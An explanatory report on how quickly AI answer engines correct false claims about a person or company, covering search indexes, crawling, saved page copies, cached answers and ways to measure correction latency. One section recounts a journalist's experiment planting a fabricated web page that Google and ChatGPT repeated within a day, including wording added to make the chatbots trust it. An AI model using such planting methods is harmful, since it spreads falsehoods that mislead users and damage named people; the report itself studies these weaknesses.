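# How quickly AI answer engines can correct a false claim about a person or company

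## What is an answer engine, and where can a false claim about someone be stored?

An answer engine is a service that uses a language model, a program that has learned the patterns of a very large body of text, to answer questions in prose. It usually searches the web first. Examples include ChatGPT when it searches, Perplexity, and the AI Overviews that Google places above its ordinary search results. The company that runs an answer engine is its provider. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) cites a Google figure of more than two billion users for AI Overviews.

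Some of the replies contain false claims about a named person or company, such as a lawsuit nobody filed or a conviction no court handed down. Such answers have led to disputes in Munich and Minnesota, where the solar company Wolf River Electric sued Google. Readers seldom open the sources behind an answer. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center study in which Google users clicked a link inside an AI summary only 1% of the time.

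A false claim that an answer engine repeats can be stored in a web page, the provider's index of the web, a saved copy of the page, a saved copy of the answer, or the model itself. Different people control these places, which change at different speeds, so the time a correction takes depends a good deal on where the claim is stored. Unlike with a newspaper article, there is often no single text to amend.

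### One question on its way through the engine

When someone asks "Has company X been sued?", the engine might not search the web before it answers. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Web search*, the model can choose whether to search based on the prompt, unless the developer requires it to. Google's engine likewise writes an overview for only some queries. Xu and colleagues sent Google 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026 and got an overview for 13.7% of them. The share was 64.7% for queries phrased as questions, and 70 of the 87 that began with "has" produced an overview. Those queries were about popular topics, and searches for a small firm might get different results, but questions worded like the one about company X tend to bring up an overview.

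When an answer engine doesn't search, its answer comes from the model's weights, which are numbers set during training. The weights don't store a claim about a company as a sentence that an engineer could find and delete. The model also has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing.

When the engine searches, it first retrieves pages or passages and gives them to the model, which then answers. It seldom searches for the user's exact words. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, when ChatGPT uses an outside search provider, it typically rewrites the question into one or more targeted queries and may send more after seeing the first results. Google calls its own version "query fan-out". The question about company X might turn into searches for "company X lawsuit", "company X settlement" and "company X complaints", each with its own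 results. Someone at company X who types the original question into an ordinary search box may therefore not see the pages the model used.

Retrieval draws on the search index, the provider's searchable record of web pages. A crawler, a program that visits pages automatically, updates the record each time it returns to a page, so a false claim can stay in the index after the page's owner has corrected it. Google's guide for website owners states that its AI features retrieve pages from the ordinary Search index, and that a page outside the index cannot appear in them. Checking only the first page of search results can miss sources, since Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains cited in overviews did not appear there for the same query. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) also describes a model that works alongside the Knowledge Graph, the company's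 database of facts, where a wrong entry could remain even after every web page is corrected.

An index entry may yield only a title and a snippet, so the engine often fetches the page as well. Many services then keep a copy of the page, stored separately from the index. AWS's documentation, *Web Search*, describes a "Search" operation that returns titles, addresses and snippets from an index, and a "Fetch" operation that retrieves saved page content. By default, neither operation accesses the live web. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all answered one customer's question from a page fetched for another, and that these copies could lag the live page by half an hour to a day or more. The answers didn't show how old the copy was. None of the three services read text that a page supplies only through JavaScript, the code a browser runs to fill in parts of a page. If a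 newspaper's website adds its correction notices that way, the model will miss them even though human readers can see them.

The model now writes the answer using the question and some passages. Its weights still affect how it interprets the passages and what it adds to them. According to OpenAI's developer guide, the model often consults more pages than it cites, so the links beside the answer are an incomplete list of its sources.

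Last, the service may save the finished text, called a cached answer, and show it again to the next person who asks. Unlike with a page copy, the model writes nothing new, so the old sentence can reappear even when the page, the index and the page copy are all correct. Cached answers and page copies are hard to tell apart from outside. Chen and colleagues did so by planting several secret codes on one page and asking about a different code each time. The later code had not appeared in any earlier answer, so a correct reply without a new visit to the page could only have come from a saved copy of the page. They showed that services reuse pages, but did not establish how often services replay whole answers.

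### Four ways a false claim comes about

Which store has to change depends on how the falsehood arose. The examples that follow are invented.

A source page may be false. Suppose a blogger writes that a supplier has sued company X over unpaid bills, when no supplier has, and the engine retrieves the post and repeats it accurately. The blogger or the site's host has to change the page, and then the index and any copies of the page have to be updated. Google's guide advises site owners to check their pages for factual errors, but that helps company X only with pages it owns. The engine's provider can also exclude the post from retrieval without waiting for the blogger, so that the engine stops using it even though it remains on the web.

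A source can be accurate when published and later go out of date. Suppose a supplier sued company X in 2023, a newspaper accurately reported it, and a court dismissed the case in 2025. An engine that answers "Yes, a supplier is suing company X" is now wrong. If the newspaper has since added a note about the dismissal, the outdated claim is stored in the engine's index or its copy of the page, and fetching the page again should update it. If no page mentions the dismissal, someone has to publish one that does. If the engine answered without searching, using a model with a 2024 knowledge cutoff, the outdated claim is stored in the model's weights, and editing a web page won't change them.

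Sometimes every source is right but the model combines them wrongly. For example, one company X, in Leeds, sells roof tiles and has never been in court, while another company X, in Ohio, makes ladders and is defending a lawsuit. The engine retrieves pages about both and attributes the Ohio lawsuit to the Leeds firm. Or it finds an article about a lawsuit against a competitor that quotes the Leeds firm's director, and names the Leeds firm as the defendant. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which classifies language model errors, calls this "conflation of facts". Since no page is wrong, a correction has to change what retrieval supplies, the weights that led the model to make the link, or the Knowledge Graph if the two firms share an entry there. The Leeds firm can publish a page saying it is unrelated to the Ohio one. That may well help, but only if the engine retrieves the page and the model uses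 it.

The remaining possibility is that the model invents the false claim. Suppose nobody has ever written anything about company X and the courts, but the model states that the company paid two million dollars in 2021 to settle a claim over faulty wiring. *Beyond Accuracy* calls this "factual fabrication". The fault is in the model's weights. The provider can change them by retraining, which means further training on new data, or by knowledge editing, which alters a small part of the weights so that the model gives a different answer about one fact. The provider can also use blocking, which keeps the sentence from the reader but leaves the weights unchanged.

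Whatever the origin, any cached answer with the claim in it has to go too.

The best available count only partly shows how common each origin is. Xu and colleagues broke 7,491 overviews into 98,020 single claims and compared each claim with the pages the overview cited. They found that 7.0% appeared in none of the cited pages, 2.7% contradicted a cited page, and 1.4% rested on cited pages that disagreed. These figures are probably too high because the comparison left out social media and video pages. On the most generous assumption about those pages, the combined share falls from 11.0% to about 5.3%. More importantly for company X, the comparison tests whether claims match their sources, not whether they are true. A false claim about a lawsuit, copied accurately from the blog, would count as well supported. A claim that appears in no cited page could be a wrong link between true facts, an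 invention, or something true that the model took from its weights.

To resolve an individual complaint, someone has to trace the claim to its origin. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that a generated statement about a person must be traceable to the retrieved page or training source behind it, or be marked as unsupported, because the organisation responsible has to find the statement before it can rectify or erase it. Outsiders mostly cannot trace claims themselves. Chen and colleagues point out that when a cited answer is wrong, users cannot tell whether the page, the retrieval or the model is at fault. A claim can also spread between the web and the model. If the blogger's post was online long enough to enter the training data, the model can keep producing the claim after the post is gone. An invented lawsuit can acquire a source if someone pastes the engine's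 answer into a forum and the crawler picks it up.

### Measuring the time to a correction

The clock starts with notice, the first message telling the provider which statement is false and about whom. Correction latency is the time from notice until the engine has durably stopped making the claim. It is the sum of five stages:

L = t(reach) + t(assess) + t(fix) + t(spread) + t(check)

The complaint first has to reach someone who can act on it, and clicking a feedback button may never get it there. In company X's case, that person must then establish that no lawsuit exists, which is harder than confirming a real one, and work out which store holds the claim. The fix might then be to drop a page from retrieval or change the model's weights.

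Then the fix has to spread through the index, the page copies and the cached answers, which doesn't always go smoothly. In tests by Chen and colleagues on pages they had updated, about 60% of OpenAI's follow-up answers still gave the old content after its fetcher had collected the new version.

Finally, someone checks the result rather than taking the provider's word for it. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) classified media reports of how organisations responded to AI incidents. They warn that a reported restriction or commitment does not establish that anyone carried it out or that it worked. If the false claim still appears, the case goes back to an earlier stage, and the extra time counts towards the total correction time.

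OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* lists 76,626 correction requests with an average response time of under 72 hours. This is how long OpenAI took to respond, not necessarily how long an answer took to change. The page mentions failure to verify an account as a ground for refusal, so many of the requests may have concerned account details rather than what ChatGPT tells other people.

The measured correction time also depends on which event counts as the end. Suppose the complaint about company X takes two days to reach the right person and five to assess, and the fix takes one day to make and two to spread. On day 10, the company's lawyer repeats the question and gets a clean answer. On day 16, a customer asks, "Is company X in legal trouble?", and the answer mentions the false lawsuit again. The provider extends the fix, but the claim returns on day 24, after which nobody sees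 it again. The correction took 10 days if measured to the first clean answer, but 24 if measured to the last recurrence, meaning the last time the claim returned after it seemed to be gone. The extra 14 days belong to the checking stage.

An answer engine can give an answer without the false claim before anyone has corrected it. Southern, writing about faulty health summaries in the trade publication Search Engine Journal, noted that the same query can produce different summaries at different times. Google similarly warned that AI Mode, its conversational form of search, may respond differently to two questions on the same topic if they are framed differently. If the false lawsuit appears in one answer out of five, a person who asks once has a four-in-five chance of not seeing it, even though nothing has been corrected.

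The later date is the one that matters to company X. A bank's credit officer who reads about the lawsuit on day 24 may refuse a loan, even though the company's lawyer got a clean answer two weeks earlier. But the later date can only be identified in hindsight. On day 25 nobody can know that the claim appeared for the last time on day 24, so someone has to keep asking for several weeks without a recurrence before calling the correction a success. Those weeks make the latency figure more reliable but aren't counted in it.

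### Correcting, suppressing and withdrawing

A claim can stop appearing for different reasons. In a full correction, the engine gives accurate information instead, such as "There is no record of a lawsuit against company X" or "A supplier sued in 2023 and the court dismissed the case." In suppression, the engine leaves out the subject or gives no answers about company X at all. In a withdrawal, the provider takes the model or the whole feature offline for everyone.

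Any of these outcomes ends the measured delay if it lasts, so a single latency figure doesn't show which one happened. The difference may matter a great deal to the person concerned. Suppression keeps the false claim from new readers, but anyone who saw the old answer and comes back to check finds no denial. Blocking a whole name also removes accurate information, possibly about other people who share the name. The block leaves the model's weights unchanged, so a wording that gets past it can bring the claim back. Withdrawing the product is more thorough while it lasts, but it also removes every correct answer the product would have given.

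Providers' procedures mix the first two. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* lets people covered by certain privacy laws ask that information about them stop appearing in responses, and lists inaccuracy among the possible grounds. The remedy it offers for an inaccuracy is to omit the information rather than correct it. A passage of OpenAI's privacy policy reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Provision record* also lets people request "a correction or removal" of inaccurate output about themselves. Correction may not be available in practice, however. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recounts a 2024 complaint about a wrong date of birth, which OpenAI said it could not correct.

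## How soon does a corrected web page enter the search index?

After someone corrects the web page behind a false claim, the search index still has to be updated. Google tells site owners that crawling can take "anywhere from a few days to a few weeks". This wait is part of the spreading stage of a correction. The answer engine's provider can avoid it by excluding the page from retrieval, but a company that has persuaded only the page's owner has to wait.

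### From the edited page to the index

Suppose the blogger who wrote about the imaginary lawsuit against company X deletes the sentence. Google's index keeps the old version until its crawler, Googlebot, returns to the page. Google divides the process into crawling, indexing and serving. During crawling, Googlebot downloads the page. During indexing, Google's software analyses the text, identifies the main address if several carry the same content, and stores the result. During serving, Google matches a user's question with the stored pages.

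The edit can get stuck at any of these points. The crawler may not return for weeks. If the post exists at two addresses and the blogger edits only one, Google may treat the unedited one as the main version. Google does not guarantee that it will crawl, index or serve any given page.

The delay before a crawler sees an edit depends mostly on how often the crawler visits the page. If it visits every R days and the blogger makes the edit at a random time between visits, the delay is R/2 days on average and R days at most. The average would be 12 hours for a page crawled daily and 30 days for one crawled every 60 days. These intervals are invented, but they show why a single figure for re-crawl time isn't very useful.

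Company X might also publish a denial as a new page on its own website, which the crawler would first have to discover. Google says its crawlers move from page to page by following links, so a denial that no other page links to could take longer to find than an edit to a page Google already knows about.

### Who can speed it up

The blogger can ask Google to visit the page sooner through the URL Inspection tool in Search Console, Google's set of tools for site owners. Only an owner or full user of the site's account can make a request, and Google sets a quota. Asking repeatedly about the same page doesn't bring the crawler any sooner. A newspaper that has corrected hundreds of pages can submit a sitemap, a file listing the pages on its site, instead of requesting each page individually. Google says its systems favour "high quality, useful content" for fast inclusion, so an old post on a small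 blog may not qualify.

Company X can't use any of this for the blogger's page, because Google accepts indexing requests only from people who manage the address. The company also can't use the inspection tool to follow the page's progress, so it has to ask the blogger.

People who don't control the site have a narrower option, which Google's *Refresh Outdated Content tool* explains. Anyone with a Google account can submit the address of a page that has disappeared or changed significantly. If the page still exists, Google asks for one or two words that appeared in the search snippet but are no longer on the live page. Processing can take a few days. If Google approves the request, it removes a page that no longer exists from the search results. If the page has only changed, Google removes the snippet, but the page can still appear in results, and Google doesn't update its copy of the page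 until the crawler's next visit.

Google tells people not to use the tool on a page whose current content is wrong, and a request fails if the information is still on the live page. So company X can use it only after the blogger deletes the sentence.

This limit also applies when a publisher corrects a page by adding a note, which is a common practice. The newspaper that added a note about the dismissal to its 2023 report of a supplier's lawsuit left the original sentence in place, so company X has no missing words to point to. Only the newspaper can ask Google to crawl the page again. Outsiders could point to missing words if the publisher rewrote the sentence instead, but many newspapers would have good reasons to leave the original text visible.

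Even a successful request may not remove the false claim from an answer engine's responses. Google describes the tool's effect on search results and snippets, but an AI Overview might draw on a different passage from the same page. If the same text appears at several addresses, each address needs its own request.

Google's tools also affect only Google's index. ChatGPT sometimes relies on an outside search provider, so a page can be up to date in one engine and out of date in another. Site owners can use the IndexNow protocol to notify some other search engines, including Microsoft's Bing, that a page has been added, changed or deleted. Notification doesn't guarantee when an engine will visit the page or whether it will update its index.

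### A false title that spread within a day

A new page can get into the answers much faster than Google's estimate suggests. In February 2026 the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain described an experiment that planted a false claim rather than correcting one. Germain spent 20 minutes writing a page called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" for a personal website. The page ranked Germain first, citing a South Dakota championship that doesn't exist.

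In On Point's May 2026 radio interview *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?*, Germain said that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within 24 hours. The website had little authority; Germain called it "basically a business card". Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the claim. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* suggests that Claude was either more discerning or slower to pick up the page, but the experiment doesn't show which.

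Some early answers noted that the ranking might be a joke. According to eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool the AI Models. He Succeeded* (2026), Germain then added the words "this is not satire" to the page, and for a while the chatbots seemed to take the claim more seriously. If the edit caused the change, a few words on a source page can alter an answer, and an honest correction could presumably do the same. But Germain didn't say how long the edit took to have an effect, and answers vary from one attempt to the next.

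It is harder to establish how long the claim lasted. Germain contacted Google before publishing the BBC article, and recalled that the AI's answer changed shortly afterwards. Yet The Donut's *It's surprisingly easy to 'hack' the leading AI chatbots* (2026), a newsletter item from 24 February, reported that the trick still worked on Google's AI Overview late on 23 February, after several articles had exposed it. In checks that eDiscovery Today published that same day, ChatGPT didn't mention Germain's ranking, and Gemini, Google's chatbot, described the article containing it as satirical and designed to test AI search.

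These reports can all be true. The Gemini app and AI Overviews are different products, and the people checking them may have worded their questions differently. Gizmodo, for example, asked Google which tech journalists could eat the most hot dogs and got an overview saying that no prominent ones were known for it. The On Point host tried the question live on 27 May, and Google described the story as a deliberate hoax. The host then asked whether the false answer had lasted a day or a couple of days, and Germain said "weeks".

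Nobody seems to have asked the same question on a fixed schedule, so we can't work out from these sightings how many days a correction takes. They do show that the first improved answer didn't reliably mean the claim had gone. The case was also unusually favourable, because the person reporting the falsehood was a BBC journalist about to publish a story on it, and a small company would probably get less attention.

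Exposure didn't reliably remove a second hoax either, Germain's invented list of traffic cops who were good at hula-hooping. The host of Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* searched for them during the interview, which was recorded after the BBC article came out. The AI Overview described the invented officers as real and named "Officer Maria 'The Spinner' Rodriguez" of Miami.

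Ticong (2026), in *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages*, reported in May that Google's spam policies now expressly cover attempts to manipulate AI-generated answers. Google called the change a clarification of existing rules. Germain told On Point about finding someone else using the same trick on the day of the update. The policy gives company X an argument if a competitor planted the lawsuit story to influence search results, but it is less clear that it helps if a blogger simply got the facts wrong.

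### Why planting can be faster than correcting

Germain's page had no competition. Futurism explains that the models' training data didn't contain an answer to such a specific question, so the tools searched the web and found Germain's article. Gizmodo noted that Google's figures showed no search interest in the topic, which made it easy for a single page to dominate.

A correction usually faces extra obstacles. Other pages may have copied the claim, and the engine may retrieve one of those instead of the corrected page. The model may also have to weigh the corrected page against several older ones. If the correction only deletes the claim, the page may contain no denial for the model to use.

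The arithmetic of crawling makes this worse. Suppose six websites publish the false lawsuit on the same day, and the crawler reaches each of them at an independent, random time over the next 21 days. On average, it reaches the first after 3 days, and the claim can then start appearing in answers. Now suppose all six sites delete the claim on the same day, with the same crawling pattern. On average, the crawler reaches the last of them after 18 days. More generally, for n pages and a window of T days, the expected times are:

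first page reached = T/(n + 1)

last page reached = nT/(n + 1)

Real crawlers don't visit pages at random, and an engine won't always repeat a claim just because one indexed page contains it. But a claim enters the index once a crawler visits a single page containing it, and is removed only after every such page has been corrected and crawled again. Six websites are also unlikely to correct their pages on the same day, so the real gap between the time a claim takes to enter the index and the time it takes to leave could be wider.

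Business Insider reporter Katie Notopoulos tried to take Germain's title by publishing a page that claimed she had won a later contest in Paris. Germain told Scientific American that the chatbot, either Google's or ChatGPT, still named him as champion. He guessed that the BBC article and several blog posts had strengthened the original claim in the search results, even though the BBC article said it was false.

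That is a guess about one attempt, and Notopoulos was making a rival boast rather than a correction. Still, it points to a problem for anyone publishing a denial. A page headed "Company X has not been sued by its supplier" contains most of the same words as the false story, and other sites discussing the dispute may link to the original. The publicity could help the false page rank higher, but it could also supply the evidence that gets the answer corrected, as seems to have eventually happened with the hot dogs. When Gizmodo pressed ChatGPT for real information, it called the claim misleading and linked to both Germain's original page, which was still available, and later coverage that put it in context. The answers alone don't show whether Google or OpenAI also intervened directly.

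### How quickly seven platforms picked up a skiing accident

Seer Interactive's *How Fast Does AI Learn?* (2026) reports a more systematic test, though Seer is a marketing agency with an interest in how brands appear in AI answers. It tracked seven AI platforms' answers about the American skier Lindsey Vonn, who crashed in Crans-Montana, Switzerland, on 30 January 2026, shortly before the Winter Olympics.

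Seer used 11 questions and collected 361 responses between 25 January and 6 February. It scored each response from 0 (no awareness of the crash) to 3 (an accurate account with specific details). All 78 responses from before the crash scored 0, which suggests that the scorers weren't confusing it with Vonn's many earlier injuries. The averages below are from the other 283 responses.

| Platform | Responses, before and after the crash | Average score after the crash |
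|---|---:|---:|
| Google AI Mode | 59 | 2.80 |
| ChatGPT | 19 | 2.64 |
| Gemini | 63 | 2.51 |
| Perplexity | 61 | 2.37 |
| Google AI Overviews | 39 | 2.26 |
| Claude | 60 | 0.08 |
| Meta AI | 60 | 0.04 |

On the day of the crash, Perplexity already averaged 2.0, AI Mode and AI Overviews 1.5, and Gemini 1.2. By the next day, all four were between 2.6 and 2.9. Claude and Meta AI had not caught up when the study ended a week after the crash. Claude's answers mentioned Vonn's return to competition but not the accident, while Meta AI's often stated that she had retired in 2019.

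Seer attributed the gap to web access, which is plausible for the versions it tested. But Chen and colleagues studied an Anthropic service that does fetch web pages, so Claude's low score doesn't necessarily apply to every version. Seer also calls the gap "infinite", though its data cover only seven days after the crash. If the version of Claude in Germain's experiment wasn't searching the web either, that would explain why it ignored the hot-dog page, even if it had no special ability to spot a hoax. Not searching would protect a model from a newly planted falsehood, but it would also keep the model from learning of a correction.

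The study has other weaknesses. ChatGPT's 19 responses cover only one date after the crash, 31 January. Perplexity's 61 responses cover at most 11 days, an average of five or six a day, so a same-day score may be based on only a few answers. Seer has no data from any platform for 2 and 3 February. Its daily averages are too coarse to support its advice that a press release might reach Perplexity in four hours.

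Some details in Seer's account are wrong or hard to reconcile. Seer says in places that Vonn crashed in training, but OPB's *Despite a ‘ruptured’ knee ligament, Lindsey Vonn says she will compete* (2026) reports that she crashed in a World Cup downhill race. Seer also dates the Olympic downhill to 11 February, but it took place on 8 February, according to MPR News' *Lindsey Vonn tells the AP she is not yet in position emotionally* (2026).

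Seer's description of a top-scoring answer includes the ruptured ligament in Vonn's left knee, but KSL NewsRadio (2026) reported that the rupture didn't become public until her press conference on 3 February. Averages of 2.6 to 2.9 on 31 January would require most answers to have received the top score three days before that. Perhaps the scorers were lenient, or the answers included correct guesses about the injury. The figures are therefore better evidence that the answers mentioned the crash than that they described it accurately.

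The wording of the question also affected the scores. When Seer asked about a recovery routine after knee surgery, Perplexity and AI Overviews scored 0 and Gemini scored 1, because they used older information about Vonn's knee. An engine can still give an outdated answer when the new facts are in its index.

### Why fast news doesn't mean fast corrections

A famous skier's accident before the Olympics is close to the best case for a search index. News organisations around the world publish new pages about it within hours, on sites worth crawling often. Many people search for it, and the reports agree on the main fact, so an engine can miss most of them and still find an accurate one.

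The newspaper's note about company X has none of these advantages. It changes one old page, and no other outlet is likely to report that a court dismissed a supplier's lawsuit two years earlier. If the crawler visits that page every 60 days, the correction could take up to 60 days to reach the index, although the same index picked up the Vonn crash in an afternoon. Even after the visit, the headline may still report the lawsuit as active, with the dismissal in a line at the bottom.

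Chen and colleagues came closer to this situation by editing pages themselves, but they tested copies kept after a fetch rather than how long an index takes to revisit an obscure page. Measuring that would require editing little-visited pages of different ages, recording when each crawler returned, and repeatedly asking about the changed fact. Until someone does this on a reasonable scale, Google's "few days to a few weeks" is a better planning assumption for company X than the hot-dog hoax or the Vonn crash, though it is not guaranteed.

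## How long do saved copies and saved answers keep the old claim alive?

Even after the search index has the corrected page, saved page copies and cached answers may still contain the old claim. The best evidence on this part of the delay comes from Chen and colleagues, who measured how long page copies last. Much less is public about cached answers.

### Timing page copies from outside

Providers don't let outsiders inspect their stored copies, so Chen and colleagues built two websites and logged every request. One sat behind Cloudflare, a company that delivers web pages for site owners, with Cloudflare's caching switched off. The other had no intermediary, so the researchers could check that Cloudflare wasn't causing the results. In a typical test, they asked a service about a page containing secret codes, changed the page and the codes, and asked again later. If the answer included an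 old code and the log had no new visit, the service had used a saved copy.

The tests ran from 15 September to 10 November 2026, usually with at least three runs per condition. The researchers used developer interfaces from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google, and typed questions by hand into consumer apps such as ChatGPT and Claude.

The researchers couldn't plant codes on other people's websites, so for those they used eight public data feeds whose values only go up, such as the latest item number on the forum Hacker News. The number in an answer shows when that answer was last true. They asked about each feed every 45 minutes for about three days.

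| Service | Old answers after an edit to a test page | Typical lag on the data feeds |
|---|---|---:|
| OpenAI | For about 30 minutes, and often later | About 1 hour |
| xAI | For a day or more | About 8 hours |
| Anthropic | For a day or more | About 11 hours |
| Google | Not measured | Near zero |

In a separate test, xAI fetched its pages again within 32 to 33 hours. Anthropic kept copies of ordinary web pages for more than three days, so the researchers left it out of that test.

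The lag on the feeds is how old the information is when someone asks. If a service keeps every copy for the same length of time and people ask at a steady rate, the average age equals the average wait between an edit and the next fetch, so the lags are a rough guide to how long a correction takes to arrive.

Some copies lasted much longer. One feed was a public source of random numbers run by the US standards agency NIST, and in most rounds Anthropic answered questions about it from a copy more than ten days old. OpenAI's answers about another feed were sometimes around 40 hours behind. Chen and colleagues also asked about 90 busy homepages. Anthropic's replies to developers include the time of each fetch. Of its answers, 65% came from copies more than an hour old and 7% from copies more than a week old. The other services don't report fetch times, and the researchers couldn't reliably tell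 whether their wrong answers were outdated or had some other cause.

At least for OpenAI and xAI, asking about a page repeatedly didn't make its saved copy last longer, so many questions about company X's imaginary lawsuit shouldn't keep the blogger's old post in storage. But a question can create a copy where none existed. If someone at company X asks Claude to read the post an hour before the blogger corrects it, the old text might stay in use for days.

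The results may not fully apply to company X. Both test websites were new, and a service might fetch an established newspaper's pages more often. Some of the models were small, including OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Most importantly, every question included the page's address. A customer who asks "Has company X been sued?" gives no address, so the engine has to find the corrected page first, and it may answer from an old snippet in the index without opening the page.

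Providers can also change their storage times without notice. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier study, by Sayyid-Ali, Khan and Bhatti (2026), which found that ChatGPT and Claude reused pages for only about 10 to 15 minutes. Anthropic's developer guide, *Web fetch tool*, warns that fetched content may not be the latest version and that the way the tool stores pages may change.

### When the engine fetches the correction but doesn't use it

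OpenAI's 30 minutes is less reassuring than it looks, because about 60% of its follow-up answers still gave the old content after its fetcher had collected the new page. In the tests, Anthropic never did this and xAI rarely did.

The outdated answers took less time than the updated ones and used about a third fewer input tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads), which suggests that the model hadn't read a new page. But OpenAI's fetcher visited the website exactly once per question, about three seconds in, whether the answer was outdated or updated. Chen and colleagues think the model may answer from the copy OpenAI already holds, while the visit only refreshes that copy for the next question. They couldn't see inside OpenAI's system, so this is a guess.

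The data feeds seem to fit this explanation, though. If OpenAI discarded a copy after 30 minutes and the model then read the new version, questions asked 45 minutes apart would get nearly current values. A lag of about an hour is closer to what we'd expect if each answer used the copy saved when the previous question was asked.

If the guess is right, the first question after a correction can still get the old text. That hardly matters for a popular page, but the first question about an old post on company X might come three weeks after the correction, from a bank's credit officer, who could get the old text if OpenAI still has it. The blogger's server log would then be misleading, because it would show that OpenAI had collected the corrected page during the officer's question.

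### One copy can serve many people

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI shared saved page copies between customers in every completed test of their developer interfaces. Different models from the same provider also shared copies, so switching to a newer model doesn't necessarily get a newer page.

*Claude's Web Fetch tool doesn't necessarily return the latest information* (2026), a blog post from the Japanese IT company Classmethod, describes a case where a saved copy probably led Claude to give outdated information. The author asked Claude about the limits on a table feature in the workplace messaging app Slack. Claude linked to the right page but answered 101 rows and 10,000 characters, while the page now listed 201 rows and 20,000 characters. The author changed models and asked again several times, but Claude kept giving the old figures. ChatGPT gave the correct ones. The author thought a saved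 copy was the most likely cause but didn't confirm it.

The consumer apps varied more. ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's Le Chat shared page copies between separate logins in every run. Gemini reused a page only within the same login, and Grok was inconsistent. DeepSeek, Qwen and Meta AI fetched the page again every time. Chen and colleagues report no page-reuse results for Perplexity or Copilot.

Someone checking a correction can sometimes force a new fetch by slightly changing the page's address. When the researchers added an extra item such as "x=1" after the question mark in an address, all three developer services treated it as a different page. Not every addition works, because Anthropic ignored some of the labels that marketers add to links to track visitors. A new fetch shows whether a service can read the corrected text, but it doesn't update the copy saved under the ordinary address.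 Company X's lawyer could therefore get a corrected answer while customers still get the old one.

Recent versions of Anthropic's tool also have a setting that lets developers bypass saved copies. Classmethod couldn't find an equivalent in the Claude app.

### What the website's owner can do

Websites can limit how long others reuse a page by sending a standard instruction called Cache-Control with it. For example, "no-store" means that the recipient shouldn't keep a copy, and "max-age=60" allows reuse for a minute.

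Chen and colleagues tried 19 settings and asked about each page again after 2.5 to 80 minutes. OpenAI reused every page for about 30 minutes, whatever the setting. xAI reused every page throughout the test. Anthropic also ignored the settings until mid-October. From 17 October it fetched "no-store" pages again for every question, but it still reused pages marked "no-cache", which tells a service to check for changes before each reuse.

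Even the October change was partial. The NIST feed carries a "no-store" instruction, but Anthropic still answered from its very old copy. On the public homepages, Anthropic complied with "no-store" in only 42% of its answers about pages that carried the instruction.

If a newspaper adds "no-store" when it corrects its report about company X, a service that already holds the old version won't see the instruction until it fetches the page again. To keep services from storing the old version, the newspaper would have to include the instruction before anyone complained, on every page that might later need correcting. Few publishers would want to do that, because it would increase the load on their servers.

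A service can stay current with less downloading if it checks with a website whether a page has changed since a given date and downloads the page only if it has. None of the three developer services did this in the tests. Among the apps, only Mistral's did, and only once.

A correction can also take longer if company X's website is down when an engine first tries to read its denial. Chen and colleagues simulated this by serving an error during the first question and then fixing the page. Anthropic didn't try again during the test, which lasted up to about 11 hours, and its answers kept describing the page as broken. OpenAI sent no new request for about 25 minutes, and even after it fetched the repaired page, 70% of its answers still reported the original error. xAI recovered quickly from two kinds of error but not from "404", the code for a missing page. Company X should check that its denial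 loads before sharing the address with anyone, including an answer engine.

### Why Google's near-zero lag may not help

Google's developer service gave almost current values for the data feeds, and in a small test it fetched a page again after both 5 and 15 minutes. But according to *URL context*, Google's guide to the tool involved, the tool first looks for a page in Google's index, where the content may be out of date, and visits the live website only if the page isn't there.

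The researchers' own pages were new, so they probably weren't in the index, and some of the data feeds may not have been either. A newspaper's 2023 report on company X is more likely to be in the index, where its old text stays until the next crawl. So Google's service might read a new denial straight away and still use the old version of the newspaper's report.

Here too, some failed visits led Google to give values up to about 60 hours old for two feeds.

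AI Overviews and AI Mode may not work exactly like the developer tool. Dejan, a search marketing agency, reports that AI Mode also reads Google's saved version of a page rather than the live one. AI answers have also shown signs of lagging behind ordinary search results. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overview Index Serving Delayed Compared To Web Results* described overviews that still showed websites Google had removed from its ordinary results as a penalty. In 2026, Search Engine Roundtable reported, based on one observer's tests, that this lag, which had sometimes lasted a few days, seemed to have gone. If that finding holds up, removing a page from Google's index now removes it from the AI answers at about the same time.

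Other providers' guides don't make clear how old a saved page can be. OpenAI lets developers choose between live access, the default, and stored content only, but doesn't state a maximum age for the stored content. AWS doesn't yet visit the live web, even for customers who have permitted it, and its documentation doesn't include a refresh interval. AWS also keeps separate stores of saved pages in three US regions, so the same question could return an old page in Oregon and a corrected one in Ohio.

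### How a saved answer gets reused

Developers use cached answers because running the model costs money and takes time, while looking up a stored answer takes milliseconds.

The simplest kind of answer cache reuses a stored reply only when a new question matches the earlier one character for character. Alibaba Cloud, which offers both this method and a similarity-based one, notes that exact matching doesn't recognise synonyms. A service that had stored a reply to "Has company X been sued?" would need a new answer for "Has anyone sued company X?", and might then store both.

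A similarity-based cache also reuses an answer for questions that seem close enough. It usually turns each question into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that questions with similar meanings get similar lists. It then compares a new question q with a stored question k and reuses the stored answer if

similarity(k, q) ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold that the developer chooses. A lower threshold saves more money but reuses more answers that don't fit.

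Cloudflare's *Similarity cache* describes a working similarity cache in AI Search, a product for developers. The cache compares overlapping groups of words rather than embeddings. On the default setting, "What's the weather like today?" matches "How's the weather today?", and on the loosest setting it also matches "Give me the forecast".

Similar questions can have different answers. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) points out that if a question that needs a different answer scores higher than a paraphrase of the original question, any similarity threshold that accepts the paraphrase also accepts the other question.

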